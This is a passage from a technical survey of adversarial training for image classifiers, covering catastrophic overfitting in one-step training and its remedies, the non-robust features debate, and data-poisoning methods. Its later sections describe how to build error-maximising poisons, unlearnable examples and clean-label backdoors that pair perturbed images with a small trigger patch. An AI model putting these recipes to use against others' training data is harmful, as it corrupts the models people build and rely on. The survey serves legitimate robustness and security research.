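The random start raised accuracy against PGD attacks from zero to 44%, and a slightly longer step added two points. The best result was still 4.6 points below PGD training in Wong and colleagues' table, although they described the two methods as equally effective. On MNIST, the gap was only about one point at a perturbation budget of 0.3. For small MNIST networks, they used a formal solver to calculate the exact proportion of test images whose classification no perturbation of up to 0.1 could change. It was 96.8% after one-step training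 and 96.7% after PGD training. This is strong evidence against gradient masking in those networks, because the solver does not depend on their gradients to find an attack.

Much of the speedup came from a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, which also help PGD. With both improvements, one-step training reached 45% robust accuracy in 6.3 minutes and PGD training reached it in 17.5 minutes. The original PGD training code, which used a different architecture, took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware.

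The two zeros in the table are examples of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Training seems to go well until accuracy under PGD falls to zero within a few epochs, even on the training images. Accuracy under FGSM rises at the same time and can exceed clean accuracy. The network then shows the symptoms of label leaking and gradient masking, but it had real robustness before the collapse. In robust overfitting, which also affects PGD training, test accuracy under attack instead declines gradually while training accuracy continues to improve.

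One simple response is to check PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stop when it falls. With this check, the network that started from clean images reached 38.86% PGD accuracy, and the one with the 16/255 step reached 40.38%. Both stopped early, with clean accuracy of only about 71%.

### How the main remedies act

Before clipping to the valid range, FGSM from the clean image changes each pixel by only 0 or $\pm\epsilon$, and so does R+FGSM with an even split. The successful random start with a step of $1.25\epsilon$ puts 62.5% of the changes at the limit of $\pm\epsilon$ and spreads the sizes of the rest evenly between $0.25\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. With a step of $2\epsilon$, however, clipping to $\pm\epsilon$ puts every change at the limit, and training collapses again. Wong and colleagues concluded that training examples need to cover the whole allowed region, not only its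 corners.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggested instead that random starts help because clipping makes the perturbations smaller. The average change in the successful version is about $0.86\epsilon$. But Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SORA* that this cannot explain the success of N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues introduced in 2022. N-FGSM draws noise between $-2\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$, adds a signed step of $\epsilon$, and does not clip the total to the budget. Its root-mean-square change is about $1.5\epsilon$, larger than FGSM's, yet it prevents collapse on many standard datasets. Preventing collapse therefore does not require smaller perturbations, and variety seems the better explanation.

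GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, discourages the loss surface from bending. It adds the penalty

$$\lambda\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x J(x,y),\,\nabla_x J(x+\eta,y)\big)\Big],$$

where $\eta$ is uniform noise within the budget and $\lambda$ is often 0.2. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way. To lower it, the training program has to differentiate through an input gradient, which takes much more computation than adding noise. Teymourian and colleagues also argue that the penalty restricts the network in directions an attacker would never use, at a cost to clean accuracy.

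Other methods change the size of the step. ATAS keeps a running average $v$ of the squared gradient length for each image and uses a step of $2\epsilon c/(c+\sqrt v)$, with $c=0.01$, so images with steeper loss get smaller steps. The step is nearly $2\epsilon$ for an image with almost no gradient and $\epsilon$ for one with $\sqrt v=0.01$. ZeroGrad leaves the pixels with the smallest gradient entries unchanged, since those entries are the most likely to change sign during the step.

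FGSM-PGI starts each attack from a prior-guided perturbation, based on gradients from earlier in training, instead of random noise. It also penalises the difference between the network's outputs for this starting point and for the new adversarial example. Each update still takes one attack step, but the perturbation can improve over several epochs, somewhat as it would over the steps of a multi-step attack.

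### Costs and results in a common benchmark

Most of these methods were first tested with different networks and training schedules. Pan and Yao (2026) therefore reimplemented more than twenty of them in one codebase for *FastAT Benchmark*. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a similar network on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Every run lasted 100 epochs, with the same optimiser and data augmentation and no extra training data. Each result is an average over three random seeds at a budget of 8/255.

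| Training method | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 (%) | Training time, CIFAR-10 (minutes) | AutoAttack, Tiny-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2 | 37.3 | 33 | 14.9 |
| Random start | 77.7 | 43.1 | 32 | 16.3 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6 | 47.8 | 32 | 18.8 |
| GradAlign | 79.4 | 48.0 | 94 | 17.9 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.7 | 49.9 | 44 | 19.6 |
| NuAT | 81.0 | 50.1 | 49 | 10.2 |
| LIET | 80.7 | 50.0 | 43 | 19.9 |
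| PGD | 85.4 | 44.3 | 116 | 17.0 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4 | 50.5 | 117 | 19.8 |

NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images, and LIET reduces the label information available during training. The one-step methods also use weight averaging, which smooths the network's weights over many updates, so the last row is the fairest comparison for them. In that comparison, the best one-step methods nearly match PGD on CIFAR-10 in less than half the time. LIET's lead of 0.1 points on Tiny-ImageNet is within the variation between runs.

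The remedies that need little extra computation work well. N-FGSM takes no longer than a plain random start and scores almost five points higher on CIFAR-10, while GradAlign takes nearly three times as long as N-FGSM for about the same result. FGSM-PGI does better than either, but needed 18.6 GB of memory on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 4.6 GB for N-FGSM. NuAT dropped to 10.2% on Tiny-ImageNet, so it is risky to choose a method from CIFAR-10 results alone.

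The benchmark does not show whether a method avoids collapse, because Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on a small validation set. The 37.3% for plain FGSM therefore comes from a network saved before its robustness disappeared. This selection can also fail. ELLE, a method that encourages a locally linear loss, averaged 50.7% under ten-step PGD but only 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce that average and spread. If so, the selection kept a collapsed network because ten-step PGD had not exposed the collapse.

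### Overfitting to the size of the step

Teymourian and colleagues tested a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with FGSM steps of many sizes. Accuracy was low at 2/255 but unexpectedly high at 6/255, whereas a robust network should do better against smaller steps. They call this epsilon overfitting, meaning that the network resists perturbations of the sizes used in training but not smaller ones in the same direction. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues had similarly found that training with a fixed budget gave robustness only at that budget, so they drew a random budget for each image.

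SORA chooses its step by measuring how much the loss bends. If $g$ is the gradient before the step, $p$ its sign, and $g'$ the gradient after a step of size $\alpha$, then the loss rises at a rate of $\|g\|_1$ at the start and $p\cdot g'$ at the end. If the rate changes evenly along the way, it reaches zero at

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-r},\qquad r=\frac{p\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}.$$

In the earlier one-pixel example, the slope fell from 1 to $-1$ over a step of 1, so the formula gives 0.5, the exact location of the peak. When the loss does not bend downward, there is no peak ahead and SORA uses its largest step, $2\epsilon$.

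In practice, SORA replaces the $\alpha$ in the numerator with 0.02 and averages $r$ over recent batches. At a budget of 8/255, the largest step applies when $r$ exceeds about 0.68, and $r=0$ gives a step of about 5/255. SORA then draws a separate step for each pixel value, uniformly between zero and $\alpha^*$. The extra computation is negligible because one-step training already computes $g$ for the attack and almost all of $g'$ when it updates the weights.

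PertAlign, the cosine of the angle between the same two gradients, gives an early warning of the failure. It stays high while the loss is nearly linear and falls towards zero as the loss becomes more curved. In one FGSM training run, it began falling at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged.

SORA's advantage was largest on PathMNIST, a collection of medical tissue images. It kept 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM and another recent method, AAER, both kept 1.9%. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA kept 18.6%, N-FGSM 15.5% and AAER 17.2%. SORA used the same settings throughout, and the other methods used the settings their developers recommended. Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings for several competitors, but found none that did well on PathMNIST without a large loss on other datasets.

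These results support adapting the step size more clearly than randomizing it. On PathMNIST, removing the adaptive step cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%, but removing the random draw for each pixel value lowered it only to 45.4%. Randomness may matter more on CIFAR-10, where SORA almost always chose its maximum step size of 16/255. The same step size led to collapse when Wong and colleagues applied it to every pixel.

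### Drift that barely changes the training loss

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, looked for the cause in the weights. Pan retrained plain FGSM networks on CIFAR-10 under the benchmark's conditions, and all three runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. Across saved copies of one network, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the one-step and PGD perturbations fell from 0.82 to zero.

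A running average of the weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse. Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the attack along the way. On the paths to collapsed networks, PGD accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, while the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its original level and was no lower at the end. On this account, the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so training does little to bring them back.

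The averaged weights are weaker evidence than they appear, because any average this slow would have stayed close to the earlier network. Each update contributes only 0.05% to the average, so 100 batches can replace just 5% of it. The benchmark's longer records are more informative. They include 11 CIFAR-10 runs in which the network collapsed. The average never collapsed in seven of them, and in the other four it collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the network itself.

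A 7.5% change in the loss may also matter more than it seems. The training protocol smooths the labels, so even the best possible predictions have a loss of about 1.5, while uniform guessing among ten classes gives 2.3. If Pan measured the loss with these smoothed labels, a 7.5% change would be roughly a sixth of the range between those two losses.

The proposed remedy replaces the current weights with their average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than eight points below its best value. Pan combined this reset with a new one-step method, which collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without it. With the reset, none of the four runs collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, almost the same as with PGD training and weight averaging. A run took about an hour, compared with two hours for PGD. The method also reached 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet,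 but no resets occurred on either dataset, so those results came from the underlying training method.

Final accuracy can depend heavily on when the reset happens. In one run, a threshold of eight points led to a final accuracy of 50.61%, while a threshold of ten delayed the reset by one epoch and led to 7.94%. The evidence that resets prevent collapse is also limited, as Pan calculates that four successful runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53%.

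### Losing features that classes share

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, described the change in terms of the features a network uses to recognise each class. Wheels, for example, help to distinguish cars and trucks from birds, but they also raise the score for the wrong vehicle. Wei and colleagues propose that adversarial training first makes a network use such shared features and later makes it abandon them, because training with the usual labels penalises any score for another class.

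To test this, they recorded how much each internal feature contributed to a class's score on adversarial images. They then calculated the cosine similarity of these contributions for every pair of classes and added up the positive values. In PGD training on CIFAR-10, this total fell from 25.6 when the network was most robust to 9.0 at the end of training, while robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. In one-step training, the total dropped to 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting.

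Wei and colleagues concluded that the loss of shared features underlies both kinds of overfitting. For the sudden kind, their evidence is only a correlation. They compared the network at epoch 10, at its most robust, and after its collapse, but this comparison does not show whether the features disappeared before the robustness did. The collapse could also have caused the loss of shared features. Once a network stops resisting the attack, adversarial images would badly disturb its internal features, which might reduce the similarity between classes.

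### Where the explanations agree and conflict

In both the step-size and weight-drift accounts, the gradient at the start of the attack stops predicting where the loss is high just before robustness collapses. Teymourian and colleagues saw this change about 50 batches ahead by comparing gradients before and after one step, and Pan saw it 200 to 300 batches ahead by comparing one-step and PGD directions. Both findings fit the older account of gradient masking. They also explain why the network can keep improving on clean images. Once the attack is harmless, training on its output is almost the same as ordinary training.

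They disagree about what drives the change. If the network overfits to a fixed step, training should reward the distorted loss surface, at least at the points where the attack lands. Pan found no such reward in the training loss. The gradual loss of shared features is also hard to reconcile with a collapse that takes 100 batches, unless the features disappear much faster in one-step training than they do under PGD. (A further account, that the network learns the perturbation as a trigger, has more in common with label leaking.)

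Randomly varying the step size is not enough to prevent this failure. Kurakin and colleagues varied it from image to image, and their network still failed against multi-step attacks. However, every pixel within an image changed by the same amount, and every attack started at the clean image. N-FGSM and SORA vary the amount from pixel to pixel, which prevents the network from relying on that pattern.

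Whether training collapses also depends on the weights. In one of Pan's control runs, a single reset at epoch 18 led to a final accuracy of 49.99%, although the attack stayed the same for the remaining 80 or so epochs. A one-step attack therefore doesn't always cause collapse. With plain FGSM, however, even 68 resets in 100 epochs failed to save the network. Pan attributes this to a persistent drift that carries the average with it. Such a drift is hard to explain as random movement in a direction the loss barely affects, which suggests that the attack's design still pushes the weights towards collapse.

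## Why networks learn perturbations as features

In one-step adversarial training, the perturbations come from the network's own gradients and change with every update. One can also compute perturbations in advance on one model, keep them fixed, and train a different network on the perturbed images. The new network learns from these barely visible perturbations much as it learns from ordinary image content.

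### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations contain anything that helps to classify ordinary images. They first trained a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked a target class, perturbed the image until the network assigned it to that class, and changed its label to match. For example, they labeled a perturbed image of a dog "cat" if the network classified it as a cat. They then trained a new network from scratch on only these relabeled images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

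The attack was PGD with 100 steps and a Euclidean budget of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over 3,072 values, changes each by about 2.3 levels on the 0–255 scale. Each step used the gradient rescaled to a fixed length, rather than its sign.

The researchers chose the target class at random in one version, so the visible content of an image gave no information about its new label. In the other, they used the class that came after the original on the list. Visible content then predicted the training labels perfectly, but a network that relied on it would get nearly every test image wrong. The second dataset in the table is a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs and insects.

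| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | Test accuracy, nine-class ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The networks did far better, though almost every label they had trained on looked wrong to a person.

### Predictive but fragile features

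Ilyas and colleagues explain this result with a definition. For two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big]>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y f(x+\delta)\Big]>0 .$$

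A non-robust feature correlates with the label, but a small perturbation can remove or reverse that correlation. Suppose a faint texture measures +0.02 in birds and −0.02 in frogs, while a shape measures +1 and −1. After scaling, both have a correlation of 1 with the label. If an attacker can shift either measurement by 0.04, the texture's correlation falls to −1 but the shape's only to 0.96. A frog perturbed towards "bird" therefore keeps a frog's shape and gains a bird's texture. A network that trains on many such images, all labelled "bird", can learn the texture and then recognise ordinary birds by it.

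In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the fragile features instead, by building training images that matched the originals only in the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with 85.4% clean accuracy and 48.2% accuracy under attack at a Euclidean budget of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images gave 4.5% accuracy under the same attack. When the features came from a standard network instead, clean accuracy was 87.7% and accuracy under attack was 0.8%. Changing the training data was therefore enough to make an ordinarily trained network much more robust.

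The account also suggests why perturbations transfer between networks. When five architectures were trained on the relabelled images from the ResNet-50, those that learned most from the images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

### Objections and replies

With random targets, the perturbation may also strengthen robust features slightly, and the new network could learn from those. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the random-target data but only 6.8%, below chance, on the next-class data. Goh compared the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which seems to be the ImageNet figure. The leak looks more serious against the CIFAR-10 total of 63.3%, so the next-class result is the safer evidence. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion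 and Author Responses* that they had designed the next-class version partly to rule out such leakage.

Another objection is that the new labels come from a trained network, so they carry information about what that network has learned, whether or not the images are perturbed. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, relabelled the training images with its predictions, and kept only the 18,768 images it had misclassified. A new network trained on these unmodified, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, a network trained on pictures of clothing labelled by a digit classifier went on to classify MNIST digits with 91% accuracy. Wallace concluded that the relabelling experiment is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

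Engstrom and colleagues accepted the description but denied that it was a rival explanation. The new network can do well on ordinary images only if what it learns from the old one is useful for classifying them, which was their original claim. Still, given Wallace's result, high accuracy after relabelling does not by itself show that the perturbations supplied the useful information.

The strongest counterexample came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran looked for perturbations that fool one network $f$ and no others, by minimising

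$$J_f(x',t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}J_{f_i}(x',y),$$

where $t$ is the target class, $y$ is the correct class, and the $f_i$ are ten more networks trained on the same data. With signed steps and a budget of 8/255, these perturbations fooled $f$ 98.6% of the time but sent a newly trained network to the target class only 0.8% of the time. For ordinary PGD the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%. The relabelling experiment then failed. A network trained on the non-transferring examples classified 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.7% for one trained on PGD examples.

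Some adversarial examples are therefore specific to a single model, and other models learn nothing from them. Engstrom and colleagues said they had never claimed otherwise, and that the result strengthened the link between transfer and useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls the examples that don't transfer "adversarial bugs".

Nakkiran also showed that a network can be vulnerable even when the data contains no fragile features. The data had two classes, all-black and all-white images, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 on this data, but a ResNet-18 that had fitted almost every training label, including the wrong ones, misclassified nearly all test images after a change of 0.01.

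The network trained on signed perturbations scored 23.7%. It gave 40.4% of test images the next class on the list, which is the answer their visible content would suggest after such training. It had learned from both the perturbations and the pictures, but more from the pictures. The 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues obtained with 100 unsigned steps therefore does not apply to adversarial perturbations in general.

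### Error-maximising poisons

Nakkiran pointed out that the next-class experiment also shows how to poison a training set. Class names are arbitrary, so renaming every class in the training set renames the network's predictions in the same way. If an attacker keeps the perturbed images but restores their original labels, every label moves back by one class. The network from the CIFAR-10 experiment would then label 43.7% of ordinary test images as the previous class, such as cats as birds and dogs as deer, although every training label was correct.

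Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, turned this idea into an attack on a whole training set. The attacker would ideally solve

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[J_{\theta(\delta)}(x,y)\big],\qquad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_\theta\sum_i J_\theta(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i),$$

where $\theta(\delta)$ stands for the weights that a victim would obtain by training on the poisoned images. Computing one gradient of this objective means differentiating through an entire training run. Fowl and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary attack on a model that they had already trained on clean data, with fixed weights $\theta^*$:

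$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_i J_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

A targeted version minimises $J_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i,\,g(y_i))$, where $g$ maps each class to a different wrong class. In both versions, the victim trains a new network on the perturbed images with their correct labels. The table gives the accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images of a ResNet-18 trained this way, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

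| Perturbation of the training images | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 94.56 |
| Random noise | 90.52 |
| FGSM | 76.35 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 16.53 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 9.87 |
| PGD, 250 steps | 6.25 |

Poison made with a single signed step lowers accuracy somewhat, and more on GoogLeNet, whose accuracy fell to 47.50%. Repeating the step, as PGD does, makes a far stronger poison. The PGD poison was computed on a ResNet-18 but also worked on four other architectures, reducing their accuracy to between 6% and 11%.

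On ImageNet, the untargeted poison lowered accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, while the targeted one lowered it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that untargeted attacks push images into a few of the thousand classes, so the perturbations barely help distinguish the classes and the network ignores them.

The victim ResNet-18 fitted 99.99% of the poisoned training images but correctly classified only 6.16% of their clean originals. Its errors closely followed the attacker's choice of target class. If the attacker had perturbed dogs towards "cat", the network learned to associate cat features with the label "dog" and then classified ordinary cats as dogs.

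Two further checks support this explanation. In the first, Fowl and colleagues relabelled the poisoned images with the attacked model's predictions for them, and accuracy rose from 6.25% to between 76% and 79%, depending on the form of the labels. Training on pictures of house numbers labelled by the same model gave only 30%. Those labels carry information about the model, but the pictures contain no perturbed animals or vehicles. Distillation of the kind Wallace described therefore has some effect but leaves most of the recovered accuracy unexplained. In the second check, they computed the poison on an adversarially trained model, which relies less on fragile features, and the victim model kept 81.79% accuracy.

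Fowl and colleagues removed every image that had originally shown a cat from the targeted poison with corrected labels. A network trained on the remaining images still recognised ordinary cats, because those images included pictures of another class perturbed towards "cat".

### Unlearnable examples

Perturbations that make the training images easier to classify can spoil a dataset too. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, wanted to let people publish photographs that nobody could use to train a classifier. They solved

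$$\min_\theta\sum_i\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} J_\theta(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i),$$

which is the objective of adversarial training with the inner maximum changed to a minimum. The procedure trains a source model for a few steps, then updates the noise with PGD steps that lower the loss for the correct label instead of raising it, and repeats until the model makes almost no errors on the perturbed images. The noise can be different for each image or the same for every image in a class.

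A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without noise reached about 95% accuracy on clean test images. Adding noise to the training images at a budget of 8/255 reduced this to 19.93% with per-image noise and 16.42% with per-class noise. On CIFAR-100, per-class noise reduced accuracy from 70.50% to 3.95%. Noise computed on ImageNet and applied to similar CIFAR-10 classes also reduced accuracy to around 10%, so the noise does not have to be computed on the dataset it protects.

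Huang and colleagues explain the effect as a shortcut. Noise that is the same throughout a class predicts the label perfectly, so the network can lower its loss by learning the noise instead of the picture. After that, little error is left to correct. When the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the coefficient $p_y-1$ from the label-leaking example is only −0.01. The network has therefore learned little that it can use on ordinary test images, which lack the noise. Even random noise has this effect if each class has its own pattern, although stopping training early largely avoids it.

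The shortcut explanation also covers error-maximising poisons. These contain features of a real but wrong class, so the victim model makes systematic mistakes. Error-minimising noise, by contrast, is optimised together with its source model and can converge on patterns that ordinary images do not contain. The victim has then learned little that helps it classify those images at test time.

The two groups disagree about one result. Huang and colleagues reported that error-maximising noise computed separately for each image did not stop a network from learning, while Fowl and colleagues got their best results with it. Huang and colleagues used 20 PGD steps instead of 250, which may explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it, since 50 steps were enough to reduce accuracy to 16.53%. Training time could matter too. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) found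 that the error-maximising poison does less damage when the victim trains for fewer epochs.

Both methods require the attacker to control nearly all the training data. When Huang and colleagues left 20% of CIFAR-10 clean and added per-image noise to the rest, a network trained on all the images reached 86.85% accuracy, slightly more than the 84.30% reached by training on the clean images alone. With 10% of the images clean, Fowl and colleagues measured 85.34% with the poisoned images included and 82.30% without them. The poisoned images contributed little, but they did not ruin what the network learned from the clean ones. However, poisoning every image in a single class is effective. When all the training images of birds carried noise, the network failed to recognise most birds but classified the other nine classes almost normally.

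Adversarial training undoes much of the damage from either poison, as expected if the victim relies on features that small perturbations can change. It restored accuracy to 83.01% against error-maximising perturbations and to about 79% against error-minimising ones. To counter this, *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) proposed noise that minimises the loss after an attack, which adds a maximisation step inside the two minimisations.

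### Catastrophic overfitting as trigger learning

In all these experiments, somebody computed the perturbations before the victim's training began. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that something similar can happen with perturbations computed during training, when a network in one-step adversarial training learns to recognise its own FGSM perturbations as a sign of the correct class. They call catastrophic overfitting a weak-trigger variant of training on unlearnable examples.

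In their main experiments, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using adversarial examples made with a random start and one signed gradient step, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. The network collapsed in epoch 13. The table compares this run with three modified versions.

| Network | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD, 10 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust checkpoint | 54.69 | 34.31 | 26.01 | 12.63 |
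| End of training, collapsed | 80.80 | 76.62 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With a penalty on class patterns | 73.34 | 44.15 | 33.99 | 14.76 |
| After repair on clean images | 73.79 | 44.48 | 34.35 | 15.11 |
| With a penalty on extreme weights | 74.84 | 46.81 | 36.21 | 15.70 |

Zhao and colleagues first compared the signed gradients of different classes. At epoch 5, while training was still stable, the classes had clearly separate distributions. By epoch 20, after the collapse, the distributions overlapped and the measured distance between them was zero. The researchers concluded that the network had developed a separate route for processing adversarial inputs, and that this route dominated the gradients.

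They then proposed that the signed gradients contain a pattern shared by all images of a class. To estimate it, they kept a running average $m_t$ of the signed gradients $s$ for each class $t$, and added a penalty to the training loss:

$$m_t\leftarrow 0.9\,m_t+0.1\,\mathbb{E}[s\mid y=t],\qquad L_{\text{aux}}=-\alpha\,\|s-m_t\|_2 .$$

Because of the minus sign, the loss falls when an image's signed gradient differs from its class average, which makes a shared pattern harder to maintain. With $\alpha=0.01$, the collapse disappeared. The penalty also prevented collapse on CIFAR-100, on a second architecture, and with a prior-guided training method, for which $\alpha$ had to be 1.

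This does not confirm that the class patterns exist, though Zhao and colleagues think it does. If each class had its own strong pattern after the collapse, the classes' signed gradients should have been easy to tell apart, but that is when they overlapped. The researchers themselves describe the prior-guided method's perturbations as mostly uninformative about class, with the triggers contributing only marginally. Penalties that make no reference to classes can also prevent collapse. In the researchers' comparison, a method called PBD, which aligns the network's predictions on clean and adversarial images, stayed stable in all three runs. A penalty that pushes gradients away from their average could therefore work by disturbing them in some more general way.

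### Repair and relapse

If collapse resembles a backdoor, methods for removing backdoors should reverse it. Once a network had collapsed, Zhao and colleagues trained it for one epoch on clean images and then resumed one-step adversarial training. When they updated all the weights, training was stable in all three runs, and the network ended with 34.35% accuracy under ten-step PGD. All three runs collapsed again when they updated only the early layers.

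Across five versions of the repair and two training methods, seven of 30 runs relapsed. Zhao and colleagues are more pessimistic, writing that collapse tends to return after a temporary recovery. An ordinary backdoor differs in that nothing recreates its trigger once the model's owner stops using the poisoned images, whereas every further batch of one-step training supplies new FGSM perturbations. Successful repair also fits the weight-drift account, since moving the weights back to a better region would have the same effect.

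Looking for a more lasting remedy, Zhao and colleagues found that collapsed networks had a few weights unusually far from their layer's average size. They added a penalty that grows exponentially once a weight's distance from the average exceeds about ten times that average. All three runs then stayed stable. An ordinary penalty on squared weights did not prevent collapse, and clipping the extreme weights only partly prevented it.

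The best evidence for a shared mechanism is that this penalty also helped against unlearnable examples. With per-class noise of up to 6/255, it raised clean accuracy from 10.05% to 86.48%. That is about the same accuracy as adversarial training, and it took less than half the time. With noise of up to 8/255, accuracy reached only 46.57%. The researchers suggest that a strong pattern can become associated with a label without any unusual weights.

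Per-image noise was fragile in a different way, since adding uniform random noise to the poisoned dataset raised accuracy from 13.58% to 94.22%. When Fowl and colleagues added random noise to their targeted error-maximising poison, accuracy stayed at 6.55%. The signals a network learns from two perturbations of the same maximum size can therefore differ greatly in how well they withstand added noise.

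### How far the backdoor analogy holds

*Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) independently supports part of the argument. The researchers added a small pattern, determined only by the image's class, to each training image, and one-step training then collapsed at smaller perturbation budgets than usual. This suggests that an easy, fragile class signal can cause a collapse. However, the researchers supplied that signal themselves, whereas Zhao and colleagues' argument requires the network to create one.

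In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks a pattern and a target class, and both stay fixed during training and use. One-step adversarial training has no chosen pattern or target class. The perturbation depends on the current weights and the image, so the supposed trigger changes as the network learns it. The labels also stay correct, so the network should still classify a perturbed image of a bird as "bird", and the trigger causes no error that an attacker could exploit. Unlearnable examples are a closer match because they also combine perturbed images with correct labels, but they ruin clean accuracy, whereas clean accuracy rose in the collapsed ResNet-18.

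If the perturbation revealed the correct class, adding it should make images easier to classify. Zhao and colleagues saw this on training images, where accuracy with the perturbation was at least as high as without it. In their final evaluations, however, accuracy under FGSM was lower than clean accuracy in seven of the eight collapsed networks they list, by 0.3 to almost 13 percentage points. Gradient masking alone could explain those seven results, since it requires only that the signed step lands somewhere harmless. In the eighth, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 39.40% on clean images to 47.41% under FGSM, which suggests that the perturbation carried some information about the label.

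A more direct test would compute the FGSM step from a deliberately wrong label, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. This step is meant to make "cat" less likely, but if a collapsed network has learned such perturbations as signs of the class used to compute them, it should classify the perturbed picture as "cat". The share of images that switch in this way would be an ordinary attack success rate. Zhao and colleagues leave to future work both extracting the triggers and using them to cause a collapse deliberately.

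## Perturbed images that make a network learn a separate trigger

Error-maximising poisons and unlearnable examples do serious damage only when the attacker alters nearly all the training data, or all of one class. A backdoor attacker can succeed with a few hundred altered images by combining a perturbation with a patch. The perturbation makes an image hard to classify from its content, and the patch gives the network an easier way to fit the label. At test time, the attacker needs to add only the patch.

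### Why networks ignore a patch on correctly labelled images

In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, an earlier version of their 2019 paper, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry turned to perturbations because a patch alone had mostly failed on correctly labelled images. To see why, suppose a classifier gives an image the score $c+w$ for "bird", where $c$ comes from the picture's content and $w$ is the weight it has learned for the patch. The probability of "bird" is $1/(1+e^{-(c+w)})$. For an ordinary bird with $c=5$ and a patch the network has not yet learned, the derivative of the loss with respect to $w$ is only −0.0067, so training barely changes $w$. If a perturbation lowers $c$ to −5, the derivative is −0.993, about 148 times as large, and the network cannot classify the image correctly until $w$ exceeds 5. Once $w$ reaches 7, a patched dog with $c=-4$ scores 3, and the network classifies it as a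 bird with 95% probability.

The unaltered images probably prevent the network from fitting the perturbed birds by treating the perturbation, rather than the patch, as a sign of "bird", as networks trained on error-maximising poisons do. If the perturbation adds features of a dog, thousands of ordinary dog images have those features with the label "dog", whereas no clean image has the patch.

### The label-consistent method

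The attacker starts with an adversarially trained classifier that is independent of the victim's. They choose some images from the target class and use PGD to raise this classifier's loss on each one, taking 100 steps of 1.5% of the budget. They then stamp a black-and-white square, three pixels wide, in the bottom right corner, keep the correct label and return the images to the training set. The perturbations stay fixed while the victim trains. (A later attack on video classifiers also perturbs its training examples before adding a trigger.)

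Turner and colleagues chose an adversarially trained model to compute the perturbations because large perturbations from such models tend to look like features of other classes. At their final limit on perturbation size, a Euclidean length of 300 in pixel levels, a standard model worked about equally well. The adversarially trained model was clearly better at larger limits, such as 600.

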